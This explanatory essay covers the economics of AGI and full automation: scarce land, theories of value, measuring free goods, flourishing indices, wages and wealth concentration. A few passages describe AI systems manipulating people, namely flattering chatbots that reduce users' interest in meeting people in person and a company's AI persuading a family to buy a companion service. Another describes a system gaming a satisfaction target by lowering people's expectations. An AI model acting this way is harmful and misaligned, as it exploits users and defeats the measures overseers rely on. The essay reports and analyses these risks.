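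Suppose factory workers and horn players both earn $20 an hour, and a factory worker makes 20 cups an hour. A cup costs $1 in labour and the quintet costs $50. Better machines double the factory worker's output and wages there double to $40, so a cup still costs $1. The horn players could leave for the factory, so their pay has to rise to $40 too. The quintet now costs $100, although playing it takes the same amount of labour as before.

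In Baumol's model, spending shifts to whatever does not get cheaper only if people are unwilling to cut back on it. If they insist on the same ratio of concerts to cups, concerts take a growing share of workers and money, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards zero. If they buy fewer concerts as the price rises, concerts' share of spending can stay constant while live music becomes a luxury. Baumol thought higher education was on the first path and theatre on the second. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) used American industry data for 1948 to 2001 and found that sectors with slow technical progress had rising relative prices and falling relative output, so buyers did cut back to some extent.

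Such shifts also happen because people want different things as they get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although people eat more. Imas cites an estimate that these changing wants account for more than three quarters of such shifts, and changes in relative prices for the rest.

Full automation would also undermine part of Baumol's argument. Horn players' wages rise because factories would otherwise hire them, but a fully automated factory would hire nobody. The price of human care would then depend on how many people offered it and how much customers with money wanted it, and it could fall. Land can become expensive without this competition for workers, because its supply is fixed regardless of wages.

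### A hundred times more goods on the same land

A hypothetical economy has two goods, manufactured products and land, which people weight equally. At first there is one unit of each, and people spend half their income on each. Manufactured output then rises 100-fold, while land stays fixed.

What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one good replaces another. Below 1 they are hard to swap, and above 1 it is easy. If σ is the elasticity, and it stays the same throughout, then

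spending on land ÷ spending on manufactured products = (land ÷ manufactured products)^((σ − 1)/σ).

The ratio of land to manufactured products is 1/100. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so people spend 100 times as much on land as on everything else, and land's share of spending is about 99%. With σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so people spend a tenth as much on land as on everything else, and land's share is about 9%.

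| Elasticity | Price of a unit of land, in manufactured products | Land's share of spending | Gain in living standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times higher | 99% | 2-fold |
| 1 | 100 times higher | 50% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 10 times higher | 9% | 30-fold |

The last column gives the equal proportional increase in both goods that would have made people just as well off. Factories produce the same amount in all three rows, but living standards improve fifteen times as much in the bottom row as in the top one. When the elasticity is 0.5, people with a hundred times more furniture mostly want space for it, and they bid against each other for the same space. Even unlimited manufactured goods could at most double their living standards.

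People who own no land can do much worse than the average. Suppose half the population lives by selling manufactured products and the other half by renting out land, and each group's income initially buys half of everything. After the 100-fold increase, with an elasticity of 0.5, the manufacturers receive only 1% of total income. They can afford twice as many manufactured products as before, but only a fiftieth as much land. With an elasticity of 2, they receive 91% of total income and can afford more of both.

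The evidence for housing is close to the pessimistic row. *Housing Over Time and Over the Life Cycle* puts the elasticity between housing and other consumption at 0.487, using data on American households from 1984 to 2005. *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis* (Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu, 2016) also finds that demand responds weakly to price, and that housing's relative price and share of spending have both risen since 1970. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger) attributes about 80% of the rise in house prices across advanced economies since the Second World War to land, so robots that build cheaply would solve only part of the problem.

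Still, these estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and incomes, so nobody knows whether they would hold for a 100-fold rise in output. Albouy and colleagues find that housing demand grows more slowly than income. This would hold down land's share as people got richer, but the two-good example leaves it out. Knoll and colleagues also find that real house prices stayed flat from the nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth, a period of rapid industrial growth. One likely reason is that railways and cars brought more land within reach of the cities. Cheap self-driving transport might have the same effect.

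Coey (2025) argues that innovation changes the elasticity, because people have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for expensive goods. Recordings, for example, became a substitute for Baumol's live musicians. Coey also argues that people could become enormously richer even if scarce goods absorbed nearly all spending and measured growth fell to zero. That is true when the elasticity is only slightly below 1. In the land example, an elasticity of 0.9 would let living standards rise as much as 512-fold before land became the limit. At 0.5 they could only double, as they do in Coey's own simplest case, where people want houses and computer code in fixed proportions.

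### Two doubts about post-scarcity

In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib doubt that post-scarcity will ever arrive. They define it strictly, as goods being so abundant that nobody faces a trade-off and prices make little sense.

Their first doubt is that people's preferences may approach a limit without ever reaching it. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 90% of the maximum today, 99% with ten times the consumption and 99.9% with a hundred times. This person would still prefer more to less and have to choose between goods, so markets would still have a use. That is enough to rule out the strict version of post-scarcity, but not the version in which ordinary goods are cheap and plentiful, because a person who is 0.1% short of complete satisfaction is not in need.

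Goldstein and Salib also point out that consumption per person may not rise much if the population keeps growing. If output and population both rise 100-fold, the average person gains nothing. The human population could grow that much only slowly. In one of Korinek's scenarios, the economy grows by 18% a year after full automation, which would make it 100 times larger in about 28 years. A human population that doubled every 25 years, far faster than today's, would need about 166 years to grow as much. Land per person would start shrinking immediately, but population growth would take several generations to offset the abundance of manufactured goods. AI systems could multiply much faster, as quickly as factories could build the computers to run them. If they count as consumers with claims of their own, population could keep up with output from the start.

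## Deciding what counts as value when prices stop tracking it

The household's free AI tutor is worth $200 a month to the parents but adds nothing to recorded sales. Anyone building a theory of value has to decide whether its lessons count as value, and by what standard. Economists and philosophers have given four main answers, and cheap machine work creates a different problem for each.

### Labour, scarcity, preference and capability

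Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx, in different ways, tied the value of goods to the labour needed to make them. That was a reasonable guide while nearly everything took human effort. If a coat took twice as long to make as a shirt, it usually cost about twice as much. Once machines make both, the coat takes almost no labour to make but is just as warm. Ruan adds that people are worth no less when employers stop paying for their work. Friendship and parenting, for example, never got their value from a wage.

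Smith also left a puzzle. Water keeps people alive and costs almost nothing, while diamonds are mostly ornaments and cost a great deal. In the 1870s, economists solved it by looking at the value of one more unit, or marginal utility. A household would pay almost anything for its first few litres of water each day, but the five-hundredth litre goes on the lawn. Every litre sells at the same price, and nobody pays more for the last litre than it is worth to them, so the price reflects the low value of watering the lawn. Diamonds are so rare that even the last one sold goes to somebody who wants it badly, so their price stays high.

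This theory predicts that prices fall as goods become plentiful, so abundance does not refute it. But abundance makes more goods like water, which is useful even though its price is low. Once AI systems can give everyone as much medical advice as they want, anyone who judges value by price will conclude that the advice is worthless.

Modern welfare economists mostly try not to judge what is good for people, such as whether opera is better than football. They treat someone as better off with more of what that person would choose, and often measure the gain by the most the person would pay. But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. The clerk and the driver, now living on $700 a month, might offer $20 for a medical appointment when a richer neighbour with the same illness would offer $200. The method also assumes that people have their wants before anyone tries to sell to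 them, which is false when AI systems help create those wants.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. Two people may eat equally little, one because he is fasting and the other because he has no food. Sen regards the first as better off because he could have eaten. Abundance affects this answer least, since capabilities never depended on wages or prices. But somebody has to choose which capabilities matter and how to compare them, and Sen deliberately left the list open. AI also creates a new difficulty. As Ruan points out, an assistant could do everything a person asks while gradually leaving that person less able to reconsider what to ask for.

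### A $500 service that becomes free

A hypothetical bookkeeping service is worth $500 a year to each user and costs $300. The $200 difference is the consumer surplus, meaning what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If an AI version brings the price to zero, consumer surplus rises to $500 per user, while the service's contribution to measured output drops by $300 per user.

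Statisticians correct output for price changes, so a price cut from $300 to $200 doesn't have to look like a drop in output. The correction doesn't help when the price is zero, because any quantity multiplied by zero is zero. If users spend the $300 they save on something else, total spending stays the same and doesn't reflect their gain.

Still, a $300 rise in consumer surplus is not always a $300 gain for society. That depends on why the price fell.

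| Per user, per year | Price | Consumer surplus | Provider's profit | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service costs $300 to run | $300 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| AI removes those costs | $0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Service never cost anything to run | $300 | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Provider stops charging | $0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |

When AI removes the $300 cost of providing a service, it frees $300 worth of work and materials for other uses. If the service never cost anything to run, making it free only moves $300 from the provider to each paying user. Those users may need the money more, but the service does them no more good than before. The only new benefit goes to people who would not pay $300, such as someone who values the service at $100 and now gains that much by using it.

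### Finding the value of free goods by experiment

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. Because a free good has no price, its value is estimated by how much money people say they would need in order to give it up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,885 adult Facebook users in the United States for their main experiment in 2016 and 2017. Each person chose once between keeping Facebook and going without it for a month in return for a payment. The researchers randomly set the payment at one of twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000, with at least 200 people facing each amount. They told participants they would enforce one choice in every 200, and checked for 30 days that people who took the money stayed off the site. Participants could not influence the offer, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating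 how much they valued Facebook. The researchers estimated from the share who kept Facebook at each amount that the median user needed $42.17 to give it up for a month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $33 to $54.

That comes to $506 a year, and the country had 202 million users, so GDP left out about $102 billion of benefit in 2017. Including it would have added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth between 2003 and 2017, when measured growth averaged 1.83%. A second method gives 0.11 points. Improvements in smartphone cameras, valued in a separate laboratory study in the Netherlands, would add about 0.63 points. Cameras also show how GDP can fall when consumers gain. If a phone with a camera costs the same as the old phone without one, people stop buying separate cameras. GDP falls by the price of a camera per buyer, and consumer surplus rises by the same amount.

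The 0.11 figure depends heavily on the estimated price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers when estimating this price, because a few careless replies at the extremes can distort it. Including those answers raises the estimated welfare gain from $231 billion to $1,013 billion.

One objection to this approach is that advertising pays for free services and is already in GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that Wikipedia has no advertising, and that advertisers pay for views regardless of how much the viewer benefits. Another objection is that users give up their data and attention in exchange for the service. But a user who dislikes giving up data should accept less money to leave, so the experiment measures the benefit net of that drawback.

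Two problems are harder to answer. People who badly need cash will give things up for less, so the clerk's family might give up the tutor for $50 a month after losing its pay, even though the teenager would learn just as much from the tutor as before. The experiment also measures what people want but not why. A participant who quits Facebook while their friends stay misses those friends, and might ask for much less money if they all quit together. A habit that a company had deliberately encouraged would raise the amount people ask for, just as a real benefit would.

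### Flourishing Value Theory

Ruan's Flourishing Value Theory is an attempt to define value without relying on either prices or wants. It starts from four separations that AGI could cause or widen:

- **Production and labour.** Machines make most things, so neither effort nor wages show what a product is worth.
- **Price and social value.** Very useful things become free, while control of a bottleneck earns a fortune.
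- **Satisfied wants and wellbeing.** AI systems satisfy wants that they helped to create.
- **Output and flourishing.** The economy produces more while people become lonelier, sicker or less free.

Ruan defines the value of a system, institution, asset or policy as the difference it makes to the lasting capability of people and communities to flourish. Evaluators must also consider who gains, and stay within social and planetary limits.

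The tutor example illustrates each part of this definition. "Difference" means a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If the parents would have hired an equally good human tutor, the AI has added no learning, and its benefit is the $200 a month the family saves. If the teenager would have had no tutor, the learning counts. "Lasting capabilities" means being able to do algebra next year without help, so higher marks on homework the AI wrote would not count. Who gains also matters, so the same progress may count for more if the teenager started far behind, though Ruan does not say how much more.

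Flourishing has six dimensions in this theory: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Ruan wants evaluators to report them separately for each affected group and to combine them into one score only for a specific decision. The theory also sets floors for basic needs such as health and material security, for agency (including freedom from manipulation and the ability to leave a service), for minorities who might suffer severe harm, and for the natural systems that people depend on. Even in a combined score, gains such as better entertainment cannot make up for a fall below any of these floors. Above them, institutions can make trade-offs openly.

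How strict a floor is depends on how people enforce it. Ruan would allow absolute limits, strict priority, vetoes or steep penalties. These differ more than Ruan acknowledges, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a penalty. An absolute limit prevents this but gives no guidance when every option leaves somebody below a floor, a situation a poor country could easily face.

Ruan also distinguishes creating value from capturing it. In the bookkeeping example, AI creates value when it removes $300 of real costs, but value only changes hands when a provider with no costs stops charging. A platform that profits by drawing people's attention away from their families may also be moving value more than creating it, and one that profits from addiction can destroy value. Publicly available scientific knowledge, by contrast, creates a great deal of value but earns its producers little.

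Ruan illustrates the theory with two firms that install identical AI agents. Both halve the human hours per unit of output and raise their profits. The first dismisses staff quickly, monitors those who remain and passes most of the gains to shareholders. The second phases in the change, insures wages, shares profits and shortens the working week. The example shows that an AI system's value depends on the rules around it, but it doesn't test how to weigh one dimension of value against another, because the second firm does better on every dimension Ruan compares. If the first firm also cut its prices by 20% for poor customers and the second could not afford to, we could not tell from the theory alone which had created more value.

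This is partly deliberate. Ruan offers no formula, on the ground that a formula could hide ethical choices that people should make in the open. Anyone applying the theory to the tutor would still have to decide:

- **Whose flourishing counts.** The teenager gains, but the human tutors who lose their customers may not.
- **The baseline.** The result changes if the alternative is a paid tutor, a better school or no help.
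- **The time horizon.** An AI tutor may help for a year and weaken independent study over ten.
- **The weights.** Somebody must say how much loneliness better grades can justify.
- **The floors.** Somebody must set their levels and decide how firmly to enforce them.
- **Who decides.** Parents, teachers, voters and the company that sells the tutor would give different answers.

### Return on Flourishing

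A companion measure does come with equations. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, calculate flourishing, *F*, as a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1. They then define

Return on Flourishing = change in *F* / resources invested.

The data would come from surveys about things like loneliness and life satisfaction, and from records of things like debt, sickness absence and air quality. Ruan and colleagues want both because surveys are reliable but too slow and expensive for companies adopting AI quickly.

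Suppose a town has $1 million to spend on its older residents and scores each dimension of their wellbeing out of 100. An AI companion app would raise emotional wellbeing by 12 points but lower relational wellbeing by 6, because people would see their neighbours less. A home-care programme would raise physical wellbeing by 4 points and relational wellbeing by 2. The table gives the return on each option for three sets of weights. Where one dimension gets a third of the weight, the other five share the rest equally.

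| Weights | Companion app | Home care |
|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One third on emotional wellbeing | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| One third on relational wellbeing | −0.4 | 1.2 |

The town can get any ranking it likes by choosing the weights, and it cannot determine the right weights by measurement. A weighted sum also lets the emotional gain offset the isolation, a trade that floors are meant to rule out. The town would have to check the floors separately, before it calculated anything.

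A geometric mean would be a partial fix. A benchmark of AI models that Ruan and colleagues cite uses one so that a strong score on one dimension cannot hide a weak score on another. The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50, while their geometric mean is 30. But a large enough gain on one dimension can still offset a loss on another. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tried the method in the field, and say it is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function.

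### Having enough, within limits

The post-growth economists O'Neill and colleagues propose satisficing instead of maximising, which avoids much of the weighting problem. By this they mean meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They use the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut framework, which has an inner edge of social minimums, including health, education and employment, and an outer edge of ecological limits, such as those on climate change and water use. The aim is to get everybody into the space between.

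The Doughnut has been applied to an invented scenario in which AI improves health, education and access to energy, but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. AI also eases the pressure on land while using more water and adding to climate change. GDP would combine most of these effects into one growth figure, whereas the Doughnut shows each shortfall separately.

The outer edge serves the same purpose as Ruan's planetary floors, and such limits matter most if AI makes production cheap. If a data centre's chips become twice as efficient but people run three times as many queries, it will use 50% more energy. O'Neill and colleagues would respond by taxing environmental damage or setting fixed caps on resources, including the energy that data centres use. A tax makes wasteful uses unprofitable, but total use can still grow if people are willing to pay. A cap prevents that growth, though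 somebody must then decide who gets the resource.

Satisficing works best as a description of the goal. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries and that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. From that starting point, almost every real decision improves some dimensions before others. Officials choosing between cleaner water and more jobs must again decide how much weight to give each.

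### When AI shapes what people want

Companies influenced what people want long before AI, and O'Neill and colleagues object to markets partly because so much of this influence comes from advertising. AI systems can go further by adapting to each person and talking to them every day. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment that assigned people to chatbots that flattered them to different degrees for three weeks. People with the more flattering chatbots reported less satisfaction with meeting people in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. This suggests that the chatbots made meeting in person less attractive, but an economist who looked only at usage would see only that people liked the product. Three weeks of self-reports cannot show how lasting or common the effect is.

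*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) builds this possibility into the standard theory of competitive markets. Under certain conditions, such markets provably leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. One of those conditions is that nobody's wants change because of what somebody else does. Perrier calls a breach of this condition an "autonomy externality". As with pollution, one party harms another without paying for it, but here the harm comes through changes in what people notice, believe or want. Unlike someone with polluted water, who still knows that clean water is better, someone whose wants have changed may see nothing wrong, so their choices are no longer a good measure of the damage.

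AI systems can also choose on people's behalf. Perrier shows that the resulting loss is limited by how badly the system misjudges its user's welfare. Suppose the clerk's family uses an AI shopping assistant that can misjudge the worth of any basket of goods by up to $10. At worst, it overrates the basket it buys by $10 and underrates the best basket by $10, leaving the family $20 worse off than it could have been. This limit is useful only if someone can measure the assistant's errors on the same scale as the family's welfare.

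A third problem arises if AI can forge convincing certificates. Buyers then cannot tell genuine goods from fraudulent ones, and both may sell at the same price. In all three cases, supply can equal demand while people end up worse off.

Some economists would call these familiar market failures, and Perrier agrees. The usual remedies of liability, audits and regulation would therefore still apply. But Perrier argues that AI makes these failures much more common and turns the shaping of preferences into an engineering problem.

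### Keeping prices and correcting incomes

A defender of prices could accept all this and still see no need for a new theory of value. On this view, the government should let markets set prices and use taxes and cash payments to correct the distribution of income. The clerk's family was $1,730 a month short, so a payment of that size would cover its rent and food. The parents know better than any official whether they would rather have a larger flat or a holiday.

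This argument has much in its favor. Prices still show which goods are scarce, as the family's rent does. Cash also avoids most of the questions Ruan leaves open, because people apply their own weights. Even Ruan would keep markets for goods that stay scarce. GDP-B could track the benefits of free goods alongside this policy.

Combining markets with transfers runs into trouble when AI can change what people want after the money arrives. A later paper by Perrier (2026), also titled *Post-AGI Economies*, examines the economic theory behind this combination. The government works out prices and payments from what people want and makes the payments, and then people shop. Suppose that between the payment and the shopping, a company's AI persuades a family to want a companion service for $400 a month. The family buys it and cuts back on food. It has spent its own money on what it now wants, so a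 defender of prices has no obvious objection, yet the payment has not done what the government intended. Paying the family another $400 might only give the company more money to go after.

Teachers and museums can change what people want without manipulating them. Perrier does not count changes that come from public information or from a person's own "admissible learning" as manipulation. This exception is sensible, but someone has to decide which learning is admissible, and that requires a view of what is good for people, which prices were supposed to make unnecessary.

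Perrier's other objection concerns rights that no amount of goods can replace. If someone would not accept any quantity of goods in exchange for the right to refuse an AI system's decision, a cash payment cannot make up for losing it, so the government has to protect the right directly. Perrier proves that the standard combination of prices and transfers fails when nothing protects such a right. The proof does not establish whether many people regard any right this way.

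The defender can give a good reply to both objections by proposing to ban manipulation, protect a short list of rights and otherwise leave prices alone. Perrier's results support such rules more directly than they support an official measure of flourishing. But the rules would need evidence besides purchases. To find out whether a companion service harms its users, a regulator has to look at their sleep, debts and friendships, or ask them after a few months without it.

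### What could go wrong with an official index

Turning such evidence into a national index that guides budgets and AI systems is very different from using it in an investigation, and the most obvious danger is paternalism. Ruan and colleagues list participation in religious, spiritual or contemplative practices among their indicators of spiritual wellbeing. They allow for non-religious traditions, but a government that wanted to raise the score could still push people towards practices they do not value. Ruan replies that satisfying preferences is not neutral either, because it favours people who already have money and accepts wants that powerful companies have shaped. This is fair but incomplete, because a citizen who disagrees with an official weight usually has to win a political argument to change it, while a shopper who disagrees with the market can often buy something else.

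Gaming would be hard to prevent once money depended on the score. An employer, for example, can reduce sickness absence by making work healthier or by discouraging sick people from staying at home. Ruan expects measures to fail if they become targets without safeguards, and suggests changing the indicators regularly, auditing them and keeping qualitative evidence. AI makes the problem worse, because a system told to raise reported life satisfaction could persuade people to expect less instead of improving their lives. Surveys are vulnerable to the same influence that makes purchases unreliable. Ruan advises against making flourishing an AI system's only reward, and would set fixed safety and rights limits and keep people in charge of the weights.

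Whoever sets the weights gains power, as the town's choice between the app and home care showed. An AI company that defined flourishing for its own products could emphasise whatever they were good at, and a government could emphasise its own strengths before an election. Ruan proposes independent measurement bodies, published methods, rights of appeal and expiry dates. These would help, but they require institutions strong enough to resist the companies and governments being judged. Fewer and simpler measures would give those companies and governments less to manipulate. People who disagree about spiritual wellbeing can still agree that nobody should go hungry or be unable to leave a service, and an outsider can check whether either is happening.

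## Working out who would own the income by default

Whatever a society counts as value, the income from producing it goes to the owners of whatever does the producing, unless people change the rules. Most people today get their share by selling their own labour. Economists have begun to work out who would receive the income if computers and robots could do all the work.

### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI with enough computing power, or compute, can do any job a person can do, including physical work through machines. It also assumes that the economy's stock of compute grows without limit.

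The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing food and energy or maintaining infrastructure. If its supply stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work. Restrepo's possible examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

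AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI ran all the power stations while people made all the deliveries. The power supply would keep growing with compute, but the number of drivers would not, so deliveries would limit the rest of the economy. Using some compute for deliveries would then be worth more than using it to produce more power.

Economists sometimes object that people would keep the jobs they are relatively best at, just as trading countries specialize in what they are relatively best at. Restrepo replies that a very large country trading with a very small one still makes some of what the small one sells, because the small one can't supply enough. Likewise, people could keep driving vans, but AI would drive them too.

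Once AI does some of all bottleneck work, output depends on compute and people in a new way. Before, each made the other more productive, so extra computers were of little use without extra workers. Afterwards their contributions simply add up:

output = A × (compute + the compute that people's work saves),

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Any supplementary work that only people do adds a limited amount on top. As compute grows, output grows at almost the same rate, however many people work.

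### A job that $2 of computing can do

If the payroll clerk works 150 hours a month, the old pay comes to $20 an hour, and the AI system that can do the job costs $2 an hour. An employer may still hire the clerk, because each hour of the clerk's work frees $2 of compute for something else, but no employer will pay more than $2 an hour. If the clerk could also do a job that takes $5 of compute an hour, the best available wage would be $5 an hour.

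The same limit applies to supplementary work. If potters earned more than the compute needed to replace them, somebody would automate pottery. In the model, potters keep their jobs only because enough people want to make pots that they will do it for less than a machine would cost. Restrepo treats a preference for human service as a higher compute cost. An AI therapist, for example, might make up for not being human by being available at any hour and remembering everything. But some buyers of Imas's relational goods might refuse a machine of any quality, in which case the cost of compute would not limit what they would pay a person.

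Suppose everyone in a small country earns $2 an hour, total wages are $1 billion a year, and the only other income comes from compute. If income from compute keeps growing while wages stay the same, wages will become a tiny share of total income.

| Income from compute | Hourly wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 | $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | $2 | $1 billion | 9% |
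| $100 billion | $2 | $1 billion | 1% |
| $1,000 billion | $2 | $1 billion | 0.1% |

Wages don't fall between the first row and the last. Even if they doubled in the last row, the labour share would be only 0.2%.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take decades. He puts the economy's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains still have far more capacity than all the computers combined. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, and the stock of compute doubled every year, labour's maximum share would take 23 to 30 years to fall to 1%. It would happen sooner if AI could do the work with fewer operations than a brain.

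### Whether wages would fall

The effect of cutting the clerk's wage from $20 to $2 an hour depends on prices. If AI could do every job for a tenth of the old wage, and work were the only cost of producing goods, prices would also fall to a tenth of what they were. The clerk's $2 would then buy what $20 used to.

Restrepo proves more generally that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they did before AGI. If their work in the AI economy were worth less than that, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already put everyone to their most productive use, so no move can increase it. The group must therefore be earning at least its old wages.

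This protects workers as a group, but the clerk can still lose if payroll is cheaper to automate than most jobs. The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would have to outbid data centres and robot factories for land. Restrepo acknowledges the problem and replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and land rents together would still rise. But the family pays $1,800 a month in rent, so any rise in land rents would benefit its landlord, not the family.

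How quickly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, AI takes over tasks one at a time, as each becomes worth automating, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of a group of workers.

### Four scenarios for wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model in which wages can collapse. The model ranks tasks by how much computing they need, and machines become able to do harder ones every year. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in new machines pushes wages up again, because it increases demand for work that only people can do. Once too few such tasks are left to occupy everyone, some people must compete directly with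 machines, and the wage falls to what a machine earns its owner.

Wages can fall suddenly after a long rise. In one example, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Rising wages during automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
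|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

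With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls by about 64% in the two AGI scenarios. This is compatible with Restrepo's proof because workers in Korinek and Suh's model also depend on machines. Full automation roughly triples the rent a machine can earn. A zone without AI would have to pay that higher rent for its old machines, and the total would exceed the value of everything it produced.

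If scarce minerals or land receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage slows the investment that had been supporting wages. Workers would gain if AI sped up research, which raises wages along with all other incomes, or if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, to keep labour scarce. These dates depend on assumed rates of automation, so they are illustrations and not forecasts. The scenarios differ mainly in whether some tasks remain too hard for machines, which nobody can infer from the tasks machines can already do.

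### Why wealth could concentrate

If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, the disappearance of labour's share of income would matter much less, because dividends would replace wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) explain why ownership could become extremely unequal. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so without strong redistribution, inequality keeps growing until something like a major war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

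In the past, more capital raised wages. A firm with one driver gains a lot from its first van and very little from its third. When owners buy more vans than there are drivers, each van earns less and firms compete for drivers by paying them more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour. This difficulty in replacing labour also explains why capital's share of income in developed countries mostly stayed between 20% and 40% even as capital grew enormously.

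A self-driving van with a loading robot needs no driver, so a third van can be as useful as the first and the owner's return doesn't fall. The rich then increase their income by saving, without raising anyone else's wages.

Wealth is already very unequally distributed. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

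Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be even higher, because much of what poorer households own is an ordinary home, which isn't used to build robots or run AI. They may be too pessimistic about homes, since some poorer homeowners will do well if land near other people stays as sought after as the housing studies suggest.

### Fifty years of compounding

Suppose two households start with $100,000 each, have no wages and earn a return of 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of its return, so its wealth grows by 9% a year and reaches $7.4 million after 50 years. The other reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 5% a year and reaches $1.1 million. The table adds two households that both reinvest 90% but earn different returns.

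| Annual return | Share reinvested | Growth in wealth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 74-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 11-fold |
| 12% | 90% | 169-fold |
| 8% | 90% | 32-fold |

If the rest of the economy's capital grows at 9% a year, a household that reinvests half of its return ends up with only 15% of its original share of the total. A household that starts with no capital continues to have none. But greater wealth does not immediately mean a higher living standard. In the first year, the household that reinvests half spends $5,000 while the thriftier household spends $1,000, and it takes about 43 years for the thriftier household's spending to overtake the other's.

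The wealth gap grows only if people save differently or earn different returns. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a future in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, so each person's share of total wealth stays what it was when AI took over.

Trammell and Patel doubt that returns would be equal, because much of the growth in AI takes place in companies that ordinary savers can't buy shares in. The portion of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. When a firm's main asset is secret technology, small investors can't judge its value, so they offer less for its shares than a large investor who can inspect the technology. Extreme inequality would make the problem worse, since a firm has little reason to sell shares to the public if a few people hold nearly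 all the money. AI might help small savers by making firms easier to value and small sums cheaper to pool, but Trammell and Patel think this would at best narrow the gap in returns.

Inheritance would also matter more. Young people now save from their wages, and parents help them partly by teaching them knowledge and skills that employers pay for. Without wages, children's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much their parents owned and passed on. An heir who spent a fortune could not earn it back, and neither could that heir's children. Poor countries would face a similar problem, since their main way of catching up with rich countries has been to make better use of their workers.

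*Astral Codex Ten* points out that large families used to break up fortunes. If a couple has four children, who each have four of their own, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. High returns weaken this effect. If the fortune grows 74-fold in 50 years, each grandchild still inherits more than four times the original sum.

Trammell and Patel conclude that unless the rich become unusually generous, essentially only a steep global tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

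### Can capital's share really reach 100%?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make it much easier to substitute machines for workers. Capital's share of income might then rise to 60% or 70%, but it would approach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital grew forever relative to labour.

Albrecht says labour would be worthless in the first case. Restrepo's model suggests otherwise, since the clerk is a perfect substitute for the AI system and still earns $2 an hour. Even with perfect substitution, labour's share of income vanishes only if the stock of machines keeps growing, so Albrecht's doubts about endless growth apply to Restrepo too.

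People stop adding to their capital when its earnings no longer cover its loss of value and compensate them for waiting. Machines may wear out slowly, but they also lose value as newer AI systems make older ones obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. With another 3% for waiting, capital would have to earn more than 33% a year for people to keep adding to it, however much already existed. If its return ever fell below that, capital would stop growing and labour would keep some share of income.

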